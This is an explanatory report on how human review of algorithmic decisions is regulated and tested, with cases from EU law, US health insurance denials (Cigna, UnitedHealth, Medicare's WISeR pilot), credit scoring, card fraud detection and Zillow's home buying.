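Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Atiku and colleagues' summary, people overseeing such a system must understand its relevant capabilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or interrupt the system where appropriate. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software for prostate scans, adds that developers must build oversight into the design, for example through pause and override controls, and that oversight should be proportionate to the risk.

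According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must appoint qualified people to supervise each system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Some medical uses will remain outside these duties. For instance, software that drafts clinical notes isn't high-risk just for writing clinical text, but it can be if it also counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. EU data protection law has separate rules on automated decisions, which the EU's highest court applied to credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment.

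Articles 14 and 26, which set out these duties, cover knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene, but they don't specify how much time a reviewer needs. An insurer that gives trained adjusters an override button and 86 seconds per claim could argue that it follows their wording. A regulator could reply that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system effectively. Neither article specifies a required test, a number of cases or a minimum catch rate that would settle the disagreement.

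The EDPS goes further in its paper, which it presents as guidance and not as an interpretation of the law. It asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and recommends regular external audits that examine how far reviewers depend on the AI and whether they should decide before seeing its answer. It also describes proposals by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", the principle that organisations should plan for overseers being biased or making mistakes. The proposals include limited terms for overseers, joint decisions and published results from tests of human oversight.

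But EDPS doesn't say what those tests should measure, how many cases they need or what result would be good enough. An organisation could publish a 95% agreement rate and claim to have tested its oversight. More useful results would include the catch rate with its uncertainty interval, the share of overrides that were wrong, and the error rate after review compared with that of the AI alone.

If the law set a minimum catch rate and companies wrote their own tests, a company could pass by planting obvious errors. A regulator could prevent this by following the example of covert tests at airports, where auditors choose the items and screeners don't know when they are coming. It could keep its own collection of difficult cases and place a few in a company's queue without warning. The company would have to give the regulator access to the queue and a reliable way to cancel the planted decisions,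 which is much easier to arrange while the product is still being designed.

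## Health insurance denials and disputed review

Nobody has published a catch rate in the best-known disputes over denials by US health insurers. Courts and regulators have had to use review times, internal documents and appeals to judge whether a person really reviewed a denial.

### How a request moves through an insurer

An insurer can refuse to pay at three stages. Before treatment, a doctor or hospital may have to request prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval. During a long stay, such as rehabilitation after a fracture, the insurer periodically decides whether to keep paying. After treatment, the doctor or hospital sends a claim, which the insurer pays or denies.

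The steps are usually similar. The insurer receives codes for the diagnosis and the treatment, usually with some medical records. It checks that the policy covers the patient and the service, and that the documents are complete. If medical necessity is in question, a nurse or other clinician compares the file with the insurer's criteria. A doctor who works for the insurer, often called a medical director, is supposed to decide on denials. The patient or the treating doctor can then appeal.

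Software can be used at several of these steps. It can approve requests that clearly meet the criteria, flag a claim whose treatment code doesn't match the diagnosis, or estimate how many days of care a patient will need. It can also select which requests staff examine. According to AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*, a model at CVS prioritized requests the company was likely to deny. This routing helps an insurer avoid approvals it would regret, but it isn't designed to find wrong denials.

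A wrong denial may never be discovered, because the patient can pay for the treatment, accept something cheaper or go without. If the patient goes without, nobody learns what the treatment would have done, which is a form of selective feedback. If the patient's health gets worse months later, the decline may never be linked to the denial. An appeal would bring the case back to the insurer. However, the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes callers who don't know how to begin an appeal or can't wait for the result.

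The insurer also has little financial reason to look. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, pays private Medicare Advantage plans a fixed monthly amount for each member, so a plan keeps what it doesn't spend on care. These plans made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

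### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna uses software called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) on claims. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna relied on it to deny claims in bulk as medically unnecessary, without its doctors opening the patients' files. According to ProPublica figures cited in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025), Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

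Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. The doctors may have reviewed some claims more carefully, but they could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, even if they had spent no time on the rest.

Cigna says that PxDx doesn't use AI, resembles software that other insurers and Medicare have used for years, and applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a fixed rule may well give the right answer, and a doctor would add little. But the rule can still give the wrong answer, for example when a clinic enters the wrong diagnosis code, and a doctor who doesn't open the file can't notice the mistake. Low prices may also make errors harder to find, since few people will fight over a small bill.

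Patients sued Cigna in 2023 over its use of an algorithm to deny claims. Under their health plans, a medical director would determine whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the algorithm. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument on 31 March 2025. He wrote that the plan's plain language didn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

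The ruling let some plaintiffs' claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. Drozd dismissed their claims for the denied benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, though he allowed them to try again. Three of the six plaintiffs lost at least some claims because they couldn't rebut Cigna's statement that PxDx hadn't processed their cases. To challenge a review, a patient first has to establish which process produced the denial, and the insurer holds that record. Cigna says it tells the doctor and patient whenever it uses PxDx.

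Drozd was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case. No court has found that Cigna's doctors failed to review the claims. Cigna was still fighting the lawsuit in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx deals with bills, while nH Predict concerns patients who may still be in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

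Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023.

The lawsuit depends on how much freedom employees had to depart from the algorithm's estimate. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients. If so, an employee who allowed one patient three extra days would have to cut three days from other patients' stays.

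In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the families allege that nH Predict's "recommendations" dictated coverage in practice, and that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from them. If that is true, a doctor's signature on each denial would be weak evidence of review, because the people preparing each case would have had a strong reason to make it fit nH Predict's estimate.

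UnitedHealth disputes this. Its subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict supports care planning and doesn't decide claims, and that qualified physicians determine medical necessity under Medicare's guidance. The law firm ArentFox Schiff sets out both positions in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith go forward. He dismissed the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the court interpreted the insurer's own documents and set no general standard for how carefully a doctor must review a denial.

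On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) largely granted the families' request for documents. UnitedHealth had to hand over:

- its policies and training for claims of this kind, and its analyses of nH Predict
- performance reviews and pay data for the medical directors and care coordinators involved
- records of its internal AI review board, and of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth
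- the names of staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential members of the class

Some of the records go back to January 2017, more than two years before the company began using nH Predict. The court wanted a baseline because a Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase followed the arrival of both naviHealth as a contractor and its algorithm, so the rates alone can't show how much each contributed. Pay and performance records could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the algorithm, but not how many denials were wrong.

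A judge gave UnitedHealth an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents after the company explained that it had to collect nearly nine years of records (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*). In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint, moved a deadline for the families' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other extensions, so the trial may be delayed further. Any trial would start more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

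The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Many online posts call this a "90% error rate", but the figure covers only appealed denials. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the reversals would amount to about 0.18% of all denials, and nearly all the rest were never appealed.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing it for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR, covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies handle the requests.

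CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the companies should automatically approve requests where possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. They normally have three days to answer. After a refusal, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If a doctor skips prior authorisation, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

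The payment system undermines human review because the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they deny claims and earn nothing from approvals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care* puts the share at up to 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned of an incentive to deny as many claims as possible.

CMS replies that it audits decisions, pays companies less when their quality scores are poor, takes back payment after a successful appeal, and can remove a company that is often wrong. But EFF, a digital-rights group that obtained internal records through a lawsuit, reports that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10% (EFF, 2026).

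Suppose a company keeps 20% of the savings and wrongly refuses a $2,000 procedure. It earns $400 if the refusal stands, and would earn nothing by approving the procedure. If one in five such refusals is overturned on appeal, the expected payment is $320, or $288 after a 10% cut for poor quality. The payment rules alone therefore favour refusal, although the cost of handling resubmissions and the risk of losing the contract reduce the incentive.

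Appeals may also correct fewer mistakes than the rules suggest. As CMS describes the process, patients can appeal a denied claim, and a claim exists only after the patient has had the procedure. If a patient cancels the procedure because of a refusal and the doctor doesn't resubmit the request, there is no claim to appeal and the company has no payment to return.

Early figures from Texas suggest that clinicians do change results. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first, or about 58%.

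This would be unlikely if physicians signed whatever they received, but it doesn't establish that their decisions were right. The first step may have been too strict, or doctors' offices may have supplied missing records in between. Nobody has published a check of the 16 requests that remained refused or the 62 that passed immediately. The figures cover only one state in the pilot's first months.

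Elsewhere, the main problem was often delay. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters from CMS to four of the six companies. In February, the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The Arizona company hadn't sent any letters. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health, the company for Washington. According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months.

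The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a rushed start and said the technical faults hadn't affected its clinical review. The letters don't show that patients lost care they needed. But in an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

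An overloaded review queue can do the same harm as a refusal when it delays a request for prior authorisation, because the patient is still waiting for treatment. When an insurer holds a proposed refusal of a bill, the patient has already been treated. Approving delayed requests for prior authorisation by default may therefore be safer. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, but doctors in Ohio still complained in March about long waits.

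Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett produced the first evidence on WISeR's results by comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that monthly use of steroid injections for back pain fell 15.0% from its earlier level, and use of the other targeted services fell 19.5%. This evidence has the same gap as the appeals data, because use would fall whether WISeR prevented wasteful procedures or necessary ones, and Neprash says they can't yet tell which it was.

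WISeR was still running in November 2026, but its legal position is unsettled. On 12 May, GAO (2026) concluded that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect. This allowed opponents to seek a repeal under a special procedure, but senators voted 50–46 on 16 July against taking up the repeal (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot in place. That law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to block the funding.

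### What the Inspector General found

In June 2026, the US health department's Office of Inspector General published the broadest recent data on these denials. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more intensive kinds of care. Both use June 2024 data from 19 insurers, which cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in this field.

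The last two columns of the table follow from the others.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials overturned on appeal | All denials never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 82% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 69% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 64% |

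For every 1,000 requests to enter a nursing facility, insurers denied 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of these denials (18%), and insurers reversed about 21 of those (95%). Insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all denials, while 82% were never appealed. If insurers would also have reversed half of the denials that nobody appealed, the total would be 58%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it would be wrong to assume that 95% of all denials were mistaken.

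Insurers deny requests for the other two types of care far more often but reverse a much smaller share of those denials on appeal. Regulators need both rates because a high denial rate doesn't necessarily come with a high reversal rate.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says the inspector general left out important context. In Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, the association says insurers also deny requests for administrative reasons, such as missing documents, and often reverse a denial after the doctor's office supplies them. It also cites evidence that Medicare has paid for unnecessary care of this kind. CVS says it reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process.

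KFF suggests another reason a reversal may not be an admission of error. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to grant most of them.

These replies make reversals weaker evidence of wrong decisions, but they don't fully justify the process. If missing documents explain most reversals, a reviewer who could ask for them before denying the request would spare patients an appeal. According to the Medicare Rights Center, patients waited about six days for the result, and 17% waited ten days or more, often in a hospital bed. If insurers reverse sound denials to protect their ratings, their reversal rates are a poor measure of how well reviewers work.

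The data also don't isolate the effect of AI. NaviHealth handled half of the requests for nursing facilities and denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. When people appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. But if people appealed other denials about as often, insurers reversed roughly 92% of those. The reports don't compare similar patients with and without the algorithm, and contractors may differ in their staff, their criteria and the instructions insurers give them.

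The figures also concern a different decision from the one in Lokken's case. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026) notes that they cover first requests for admission, not later requests to extend a stay. An estimate of how many days a patient needs matters most for extensions. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit providers of care for older people, adds that the inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files. If that sample includes denials nobody appealed, it could provide some evidence about the untested 82%.

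### What state laws ask of the reviewer

Some states now regulate the reviewer's work directly. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to decide that care isn't medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An AI tool may assist, but it may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients, and the insurer must review the tool's performance periodically.

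Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review a claim or prior authorisation request before an insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The rule covers recommendations from simple matching programs as well as language models, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its software isn't AI.

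Denying claims in batches, as ProPublica described, would be hard to reconcile with either law. It is harder to judge a director who reads the software's summary, glances at one page of the record and agrees, because that director could claim not to have relied *solely* on the recommendation. Neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials their doctors catch.

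These laws also apply to only part of the market. Federal law often overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage and for health plans that employers fund themselves, and a state can't set the terms of a federal pilot such as WISeR. A patient in Lokken's position may find it easier to enforce the insurer's written promise that clinicians will make the decision than a state law requiring them to.

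## Credit, fraud and pricing decisions

A bank has a strong reason to find loans it wrongly approved because it loses money on them, whereas a health insurer that wrongly denies care usually keeps the money. The bank has less reason to look for good borrowers it turned away, and its repayment records don't include them. Even when a company's mistakes lose it money, it doesn't always notice them in time. Zillow, a US property website, bought thousands of homes at prices set largely by an algorithm and had lost hundreds of millions of dollars by the time it stopped in 2021.

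### Where a person can still change the result

Suppose someone applies online for a $5,000 loan. The lender fetches their credit record, checks their identity and income, and uses a model to estimate their chance of defaulting. The software might approve applicants below one risk threshold, refuse those above a higher one, and refer the rest to an underwriter. The underwriter can ask for payslips, offer a smaller loan or overrule the model.

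A lender can't take back an approval once it has paid out the money. If the borrower later struggles, staff can only limit the loss, for example by agreeing to a new repayment plan. Banks commonly consider a loan in default when a payment is 90 days late. If the first payment is due after a month, the earliest defaults appear about four months after the decision, and others take years.

A card payment goes through in a fraction of a second, so a person can act only afterwards.

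| Stage | Loan | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | An underwriter can request evidence, change the amount or overrule the model | Nobody has time to look |
| Soon afterwards | Staff can reopen a refusal, but not an approval they have paid out | An investigator can phone the cardholder and block the card |
| While the outcome is unknown | Staff can help a borrower who is struggling | Staff can look for other payments by the same fraudster |
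| Outcome label | Default or full repayment | The investigator's finding or the cardholder's dispute |

Wrongful refusals are harder to detect in lending, while wrongful approvals are harder to detect in payment fraud screening. A shopper whose genuine payment is declined knows at once, and can confirm the payment by text message and try again. A borrower who is wrongly refused may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons or tell them how to get them. This helps applicants whose credit record contains somebody else's debt, but not those whose record is accurate and whose risk the model overestimates.

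### Learning about refused applicants

In the earlier example, the lender approved 800 of 1,000 applicants and refused the other 200. Of those 200, 140 would have repaid, but the lender could tell from its own records only that the number was between 0 and 200.

Lenders often fill this gap with *reject inference*, statistical methods for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. In one version, the lender applies a model trained on approved borrowers to the refused applicants, then raises the predicted number of defaults because these applicants are probably riskier than they look. If the model predicts that 40 of the 200 would default and the lender multiplies by 1.5, it gets 60, which happens to be right. Another lender might multiply by 1.2 and get 48. Neither lender has repayment data from refused applicants, so neither can tell which multiplier is better.

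David Hand and William Henley argued in 1993 that reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid, can't work reliably without extra information or strong assumptions. In 2004, Jonathan Crook and John Banasik tested some common methods on data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone, so they could check the estimates against real repayments. The methods brought little or no improvement.

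Outside credit records provide some of the missing information. Suppose 90 of the 200 refused applicants borrow a similar amount elsewhere, and a credit agency's records later show that 72 of them repaid. The other 110 found no loan. The lender now knows that between 72 and 182 of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Adding its 40 bad loans puts its overall error rate between 11.2% and 22.2%, a narrower range than the earlier 4% to 24%.

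But those 90 people may have borrowed on different terms. A higher interest rate makes default more likely, so somebody who defaulted on an expensive loan might have repaid a cheaper one. The records also leave out the people every lender refused, and lenders know least about them.

The remaining method is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse. Suppose a lender's model would refuse 20,000 applicants a year, 30% of whom would default. The lender approves 2% of the 20,000 at random, earning $400 on each $5,000 loan that the borrower repays and losing $3,000 on each default.

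| | Loans | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | 280 | +$112,000 |
| Borrower defaults | 120 | −$360,000 |
| Total | 400 | −$248,000 |

It costs the lender $248,000 to learn that about 30% of refused applicants would default, give or take 4.5 percentage points. The lender breaks even when 11.8% of borrowers default, so it was right to refuse these applicants as a group, even though most of them would have repaid.

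The sample is more valuable for finding smaller groups that the model misjudges. Suppose 80 of the 400 borrowers have short credit histories, and only five of those 80 default. That is 6.3%, but with so few loans the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. The lender could approve another 400 people from this group the next year. If the rate held, the range would narrow to roughly 4% to 9%, all of it below the break-even point. Lending to all 4,000 such applicants would earn about $750,000 a year.

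The draw has to stay random, because if an underwriter removes the applicants who look worst, the lender is again studying only people someone chose to approve. The lender can still draw more heavily from applicants near the cut-off, where defaults cost less, if it records each applicant's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

The cost to the lender is easier to justify than the harm to the 120 people who default, who may face debt collectors and years of poor credit because of a loan they would otherwise not have received. A lender can reduce the harm by making the loans smaller or waiving late fees, but people may repay loans with easier terms more often, which makes the results less informative about ordinary loans. The lender should also exclude anyone who plainly can't afford the repayments, as consumer protection rules in many countries require. The lender then learns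 nothing about those applicants from the sample, which seems acceptable.

Refusing everyone also does harm. In this example, 14,000 people a year are refused loans they would have repaid, and without the experiment nobody can identify them. Random approval is defensible if the sample is small, the loans are affordable, applicants know that the lender runs such tests, and the lender is prepared to change its rules in response to the results, since otherwise 120 people would default without any benefit.

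### A fraud team whose findings go back to the model

Fraud detection is a well-documented example of human review built into a system's design. Andrea Dal Pozzolo, Giacomo Boracchi and colleagues studied one such system with the payment company Worldline. Their paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), describes the system and how investigators work within it.

The terminal first checks things like the PIN and the balance. Simple rules, which the investigators write themselves, then block obviously suspicious payments. After a payment goes through, further rules and a trained model score it for signs of fraud. The investigators see the highest-scoring alerts in a case management tool, with the details of each payment. They phone the cardholder, mark the payments as genuine or fraudulent, and block the card if a fraudster has used it. These verdicts go back into the training data. If nobody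 disputes an unchecked payment within a set time, the system treats it as genuine.

The researchers tested ways of learning from these verdicts on more than 75 million real payments from a three-year period, assuming that investigators could check about 100 cards a day. Training one model on the investigators' recent verdicts and another on older payments, then combining their scores, produced more accurate alerts than training a single model on all the data. The verdicts are few compared with the tens of thousands of payments made each day, so they have little influence on a single model. They also cover only payments that already looked suspicious.

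In this workflow, investigators can get evidence from the cardholder that isn't in the file, stop further losses, and directly influence the model. The study doesn't measure how often investigators are wrong or how much fraud never reaches them. Not knowing how much fraud is missed matters because fraudsters adapt. Solozobov notes that they can change their methods while their payments still match the statistical profile of legitimate ones, and can also mislead a model by corrupting its training data.

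Random re-review would help less with card fraud than with health insurance. If one card in 1,000 is compromised and investigators use five of their 100 daily checks on random cards, those five checks will find one fraud every 200 days on average. Investigators would do better to use them on payments with middling fraud scores, and to study the frauds that cardholders report but that triggered no alert.

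### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow started buying homes in Phoenix and Las Vegas in 2018. According to Fortune (2022), it planned to buy from motivated sellers, charge them a fee of 5% to 9%, and resell at a profit, relying on its algorithm to estimate a home's value and how it would change. In early 2021, it began using its online estimate as an opening cash offer for some homes. By November, it had announced it was closing the home-buying business.

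An article in the AI Incident Database shows how quickly purchases outran sales.

| | April to June 2021 | July to September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 3,805 | 9,680 |
| Homes sold | 2,086 | 3,032 |
| Increase in unsold homes | 1,719 | 6,648 |

Zillow could check whether it had paid the right price for a home only when the home sold, and it added more than 8,000 homes in six months without learning what they would sell for. The article reports an average gross loss of $80,771 on each home sold in the third quarter, or $245 million across 3,032 homes, but Zillow didn't lose that much on a typical sale. KRDO reports a $304 million write-down on homes that Zillow had recently bought for more than it expected to sell them for. Companies normally include such write-downs in the cost of sales. If Zillow did, the homes it sold brought in about $59 million more than they cost, or roughly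 $19,000 each. Completed sales, mostly of homes bought months earlier, still looked healthy while Zillow was overpaying for newer ones.

Zillow's asking prices were an earlier warning sign. BloombergQuint reports that before Zillow paused purchases in October, it had already begun listing homes for less than it had paid. KeyBanc's analysts found that two-thirds of the listings they examined were priced below cost, by an average of 4.5%. In Austin, Zillow was asking an average of 7% less than it had paid, according to Bank of America's analysis in Fortune (2021). Zillow at first blamed the pause on shortages of labour and supplies.

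Zillow's home-buying business lost $381 million in the third quarter, according to the National Association of Realtors, and the company expected to lose up to 7% on another 8,200 homes it had already agreed to buy. It told investors to expect a further $240–265 million in losses in the fourth quarter. For all of 2021, Zillow reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million for the division, which also includes costs such as staff and interest. The company planned to cut about 2,000 jobs, a quarter of its workforce.

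The evidence about the staff who checked prices is less certain. Press reports at the time, relying partly on unnamed employees, said that Zillow had restricted its pricing experts' power to change the algorithm's figures and had also raised offers to win more homes. Zillow has not published how often staff corrected prices before and after any such change. If the reports are right, the company removed a working check just as it began buying homes at two and a half times its previous rate. In that case, managers' decisions, and not only the algorithm, caused some of the overpayment.

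Chief executive Rich Barton gave a different explanation, saying in a statement quoted by GeekWire that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. This is partly plausible, because prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic. But Opendoor, Zillow's larger rival, reported a gross profit for the same quarter. Opendoor then lost heavily in 2022 when interest rates rose, so its better result in 2021 may have been due to timing as well as better pricing.

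Mind Matters (2021) attributes overpayment to sellers knowing more about their own homes than an algorithm does, so they can accept offers that are too high and reject offers that are too low. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and the algorithm offers 5% too much for half of them and 5% too little for the rest. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company buys 40 homes and overpays by an average of $10,000, even though its estimates were unbiased.

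Testing the algorithm on all homes would miss this problem, which appears only among the homes that Zillow bought. Unlike a lender, Zillow could also follow up on many of the homes it failed to buy, because an owner who rejects an offer often sells to somebody else, and in most US states the sale price becomes public.

The other main explanation is Zillow's push to grow quickly. Houston (2021) describes "Project Ketchup", Zillow's secret initiative to catch up with Opendoor. Zillow had projected $20 billion in annual revenue from selling 5,000 homes a month, but in the third quarter it sold about 1,000 a month. Its staff couldn't close purchases and prepare homes for sale quickly enough, so it took longer to learn what the homes would sell for.

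These explanations are compatible, since forecasting errors and well-informed sellers can explain why Zillow overpaid for individual homes, and the push to grow explains why it repeated the mistake thousands of times before the results came in. Local pricing experts could have corrected an offer that didn't reflect a noisy road or an ugly extension, but they probably couldn't have predicted when the whole market would slow down. To protect itself against a slowdown, Zillow needed a limit on the number of unsold homes and somebody senior enough to enforce it. Buying at the second quarter's pace would have left it with 5,875 fewer homes.

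### The SCHUFA judgment

Zillow's own money was at stake, but when a lender relies on someone else's score, the person it refuses has to find out who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA provided the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

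Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's production of a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the lender would have to explain the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency that calculated it would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision.

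A company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In a 2025 judgment about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the company actually used their data.

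The SCHUFA judgment makes a nominal reviewer much less useful as a legal defence. If a bank clerk confirms a refusal whenever the score is low, the credit agency may already have made an automated decision by producing the score. European data protection regulators had previously warned that a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

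The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If clerks refuse 98% of applicants with low scores, that suggests strong reliance, but the scores could also be accurate and agree with the rest of the file. A bank could test which is true by giving clerks fictional applications with good finances and a planted low score. Clerks who refuse nearly all of these are deciding by the score, while those who ask where the score came from and approve some of the applications are also using their own judgment.

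The judgment doesn't require a person to approve every loan. A lender that meets one of the exceptions may do better to automate openly and pay for a proper appeal process than to employ clerks who routinely approve scores. The EU's AI Act also classifies credit scoring as high-risk and sets its own oversight rules, but it excludes systems that detect financial fraud from that category.

### What supervisors expect in Singapore and the United States

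On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on managing AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Institutions should have governance and risk assessment in place by 7 October 2027, and controls over each system's life cycle, including human oversight, by 7 October 2028.

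Riskier uses of AI need stricter controls. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need more scrutiny because they can unfairly deny people a service. Institutions must also keep an inventory of their AI systems that includes the people accountable for them. A bank stays responsible for AI it buys from a supplier, so it couldn't blame the supplier if a reviewer lacked information.

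MAS published a draft in November 2025 that, according to Baker McKenzie's summary, lists reliance on AI among the factors a firm should assess, alongside impact and complexity. A similar question about reliance arose in the SCHUFA case, though MAS would have firms consider it before anyone complains. Under the draft, firms would also review their controls regularly to make sure that human oversight is appropriate. A bank could include in this review a test of what share of deliberately planted errors its underwriters catch.

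US bank supervisors approach the subject through *model risk*, the chance of loss from decisions based on a model's output. Their best-known guidance was SR 11-7, from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering checks on 17 April that year. The Federal Reserve issued the new text with the two other federal bank regulators and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

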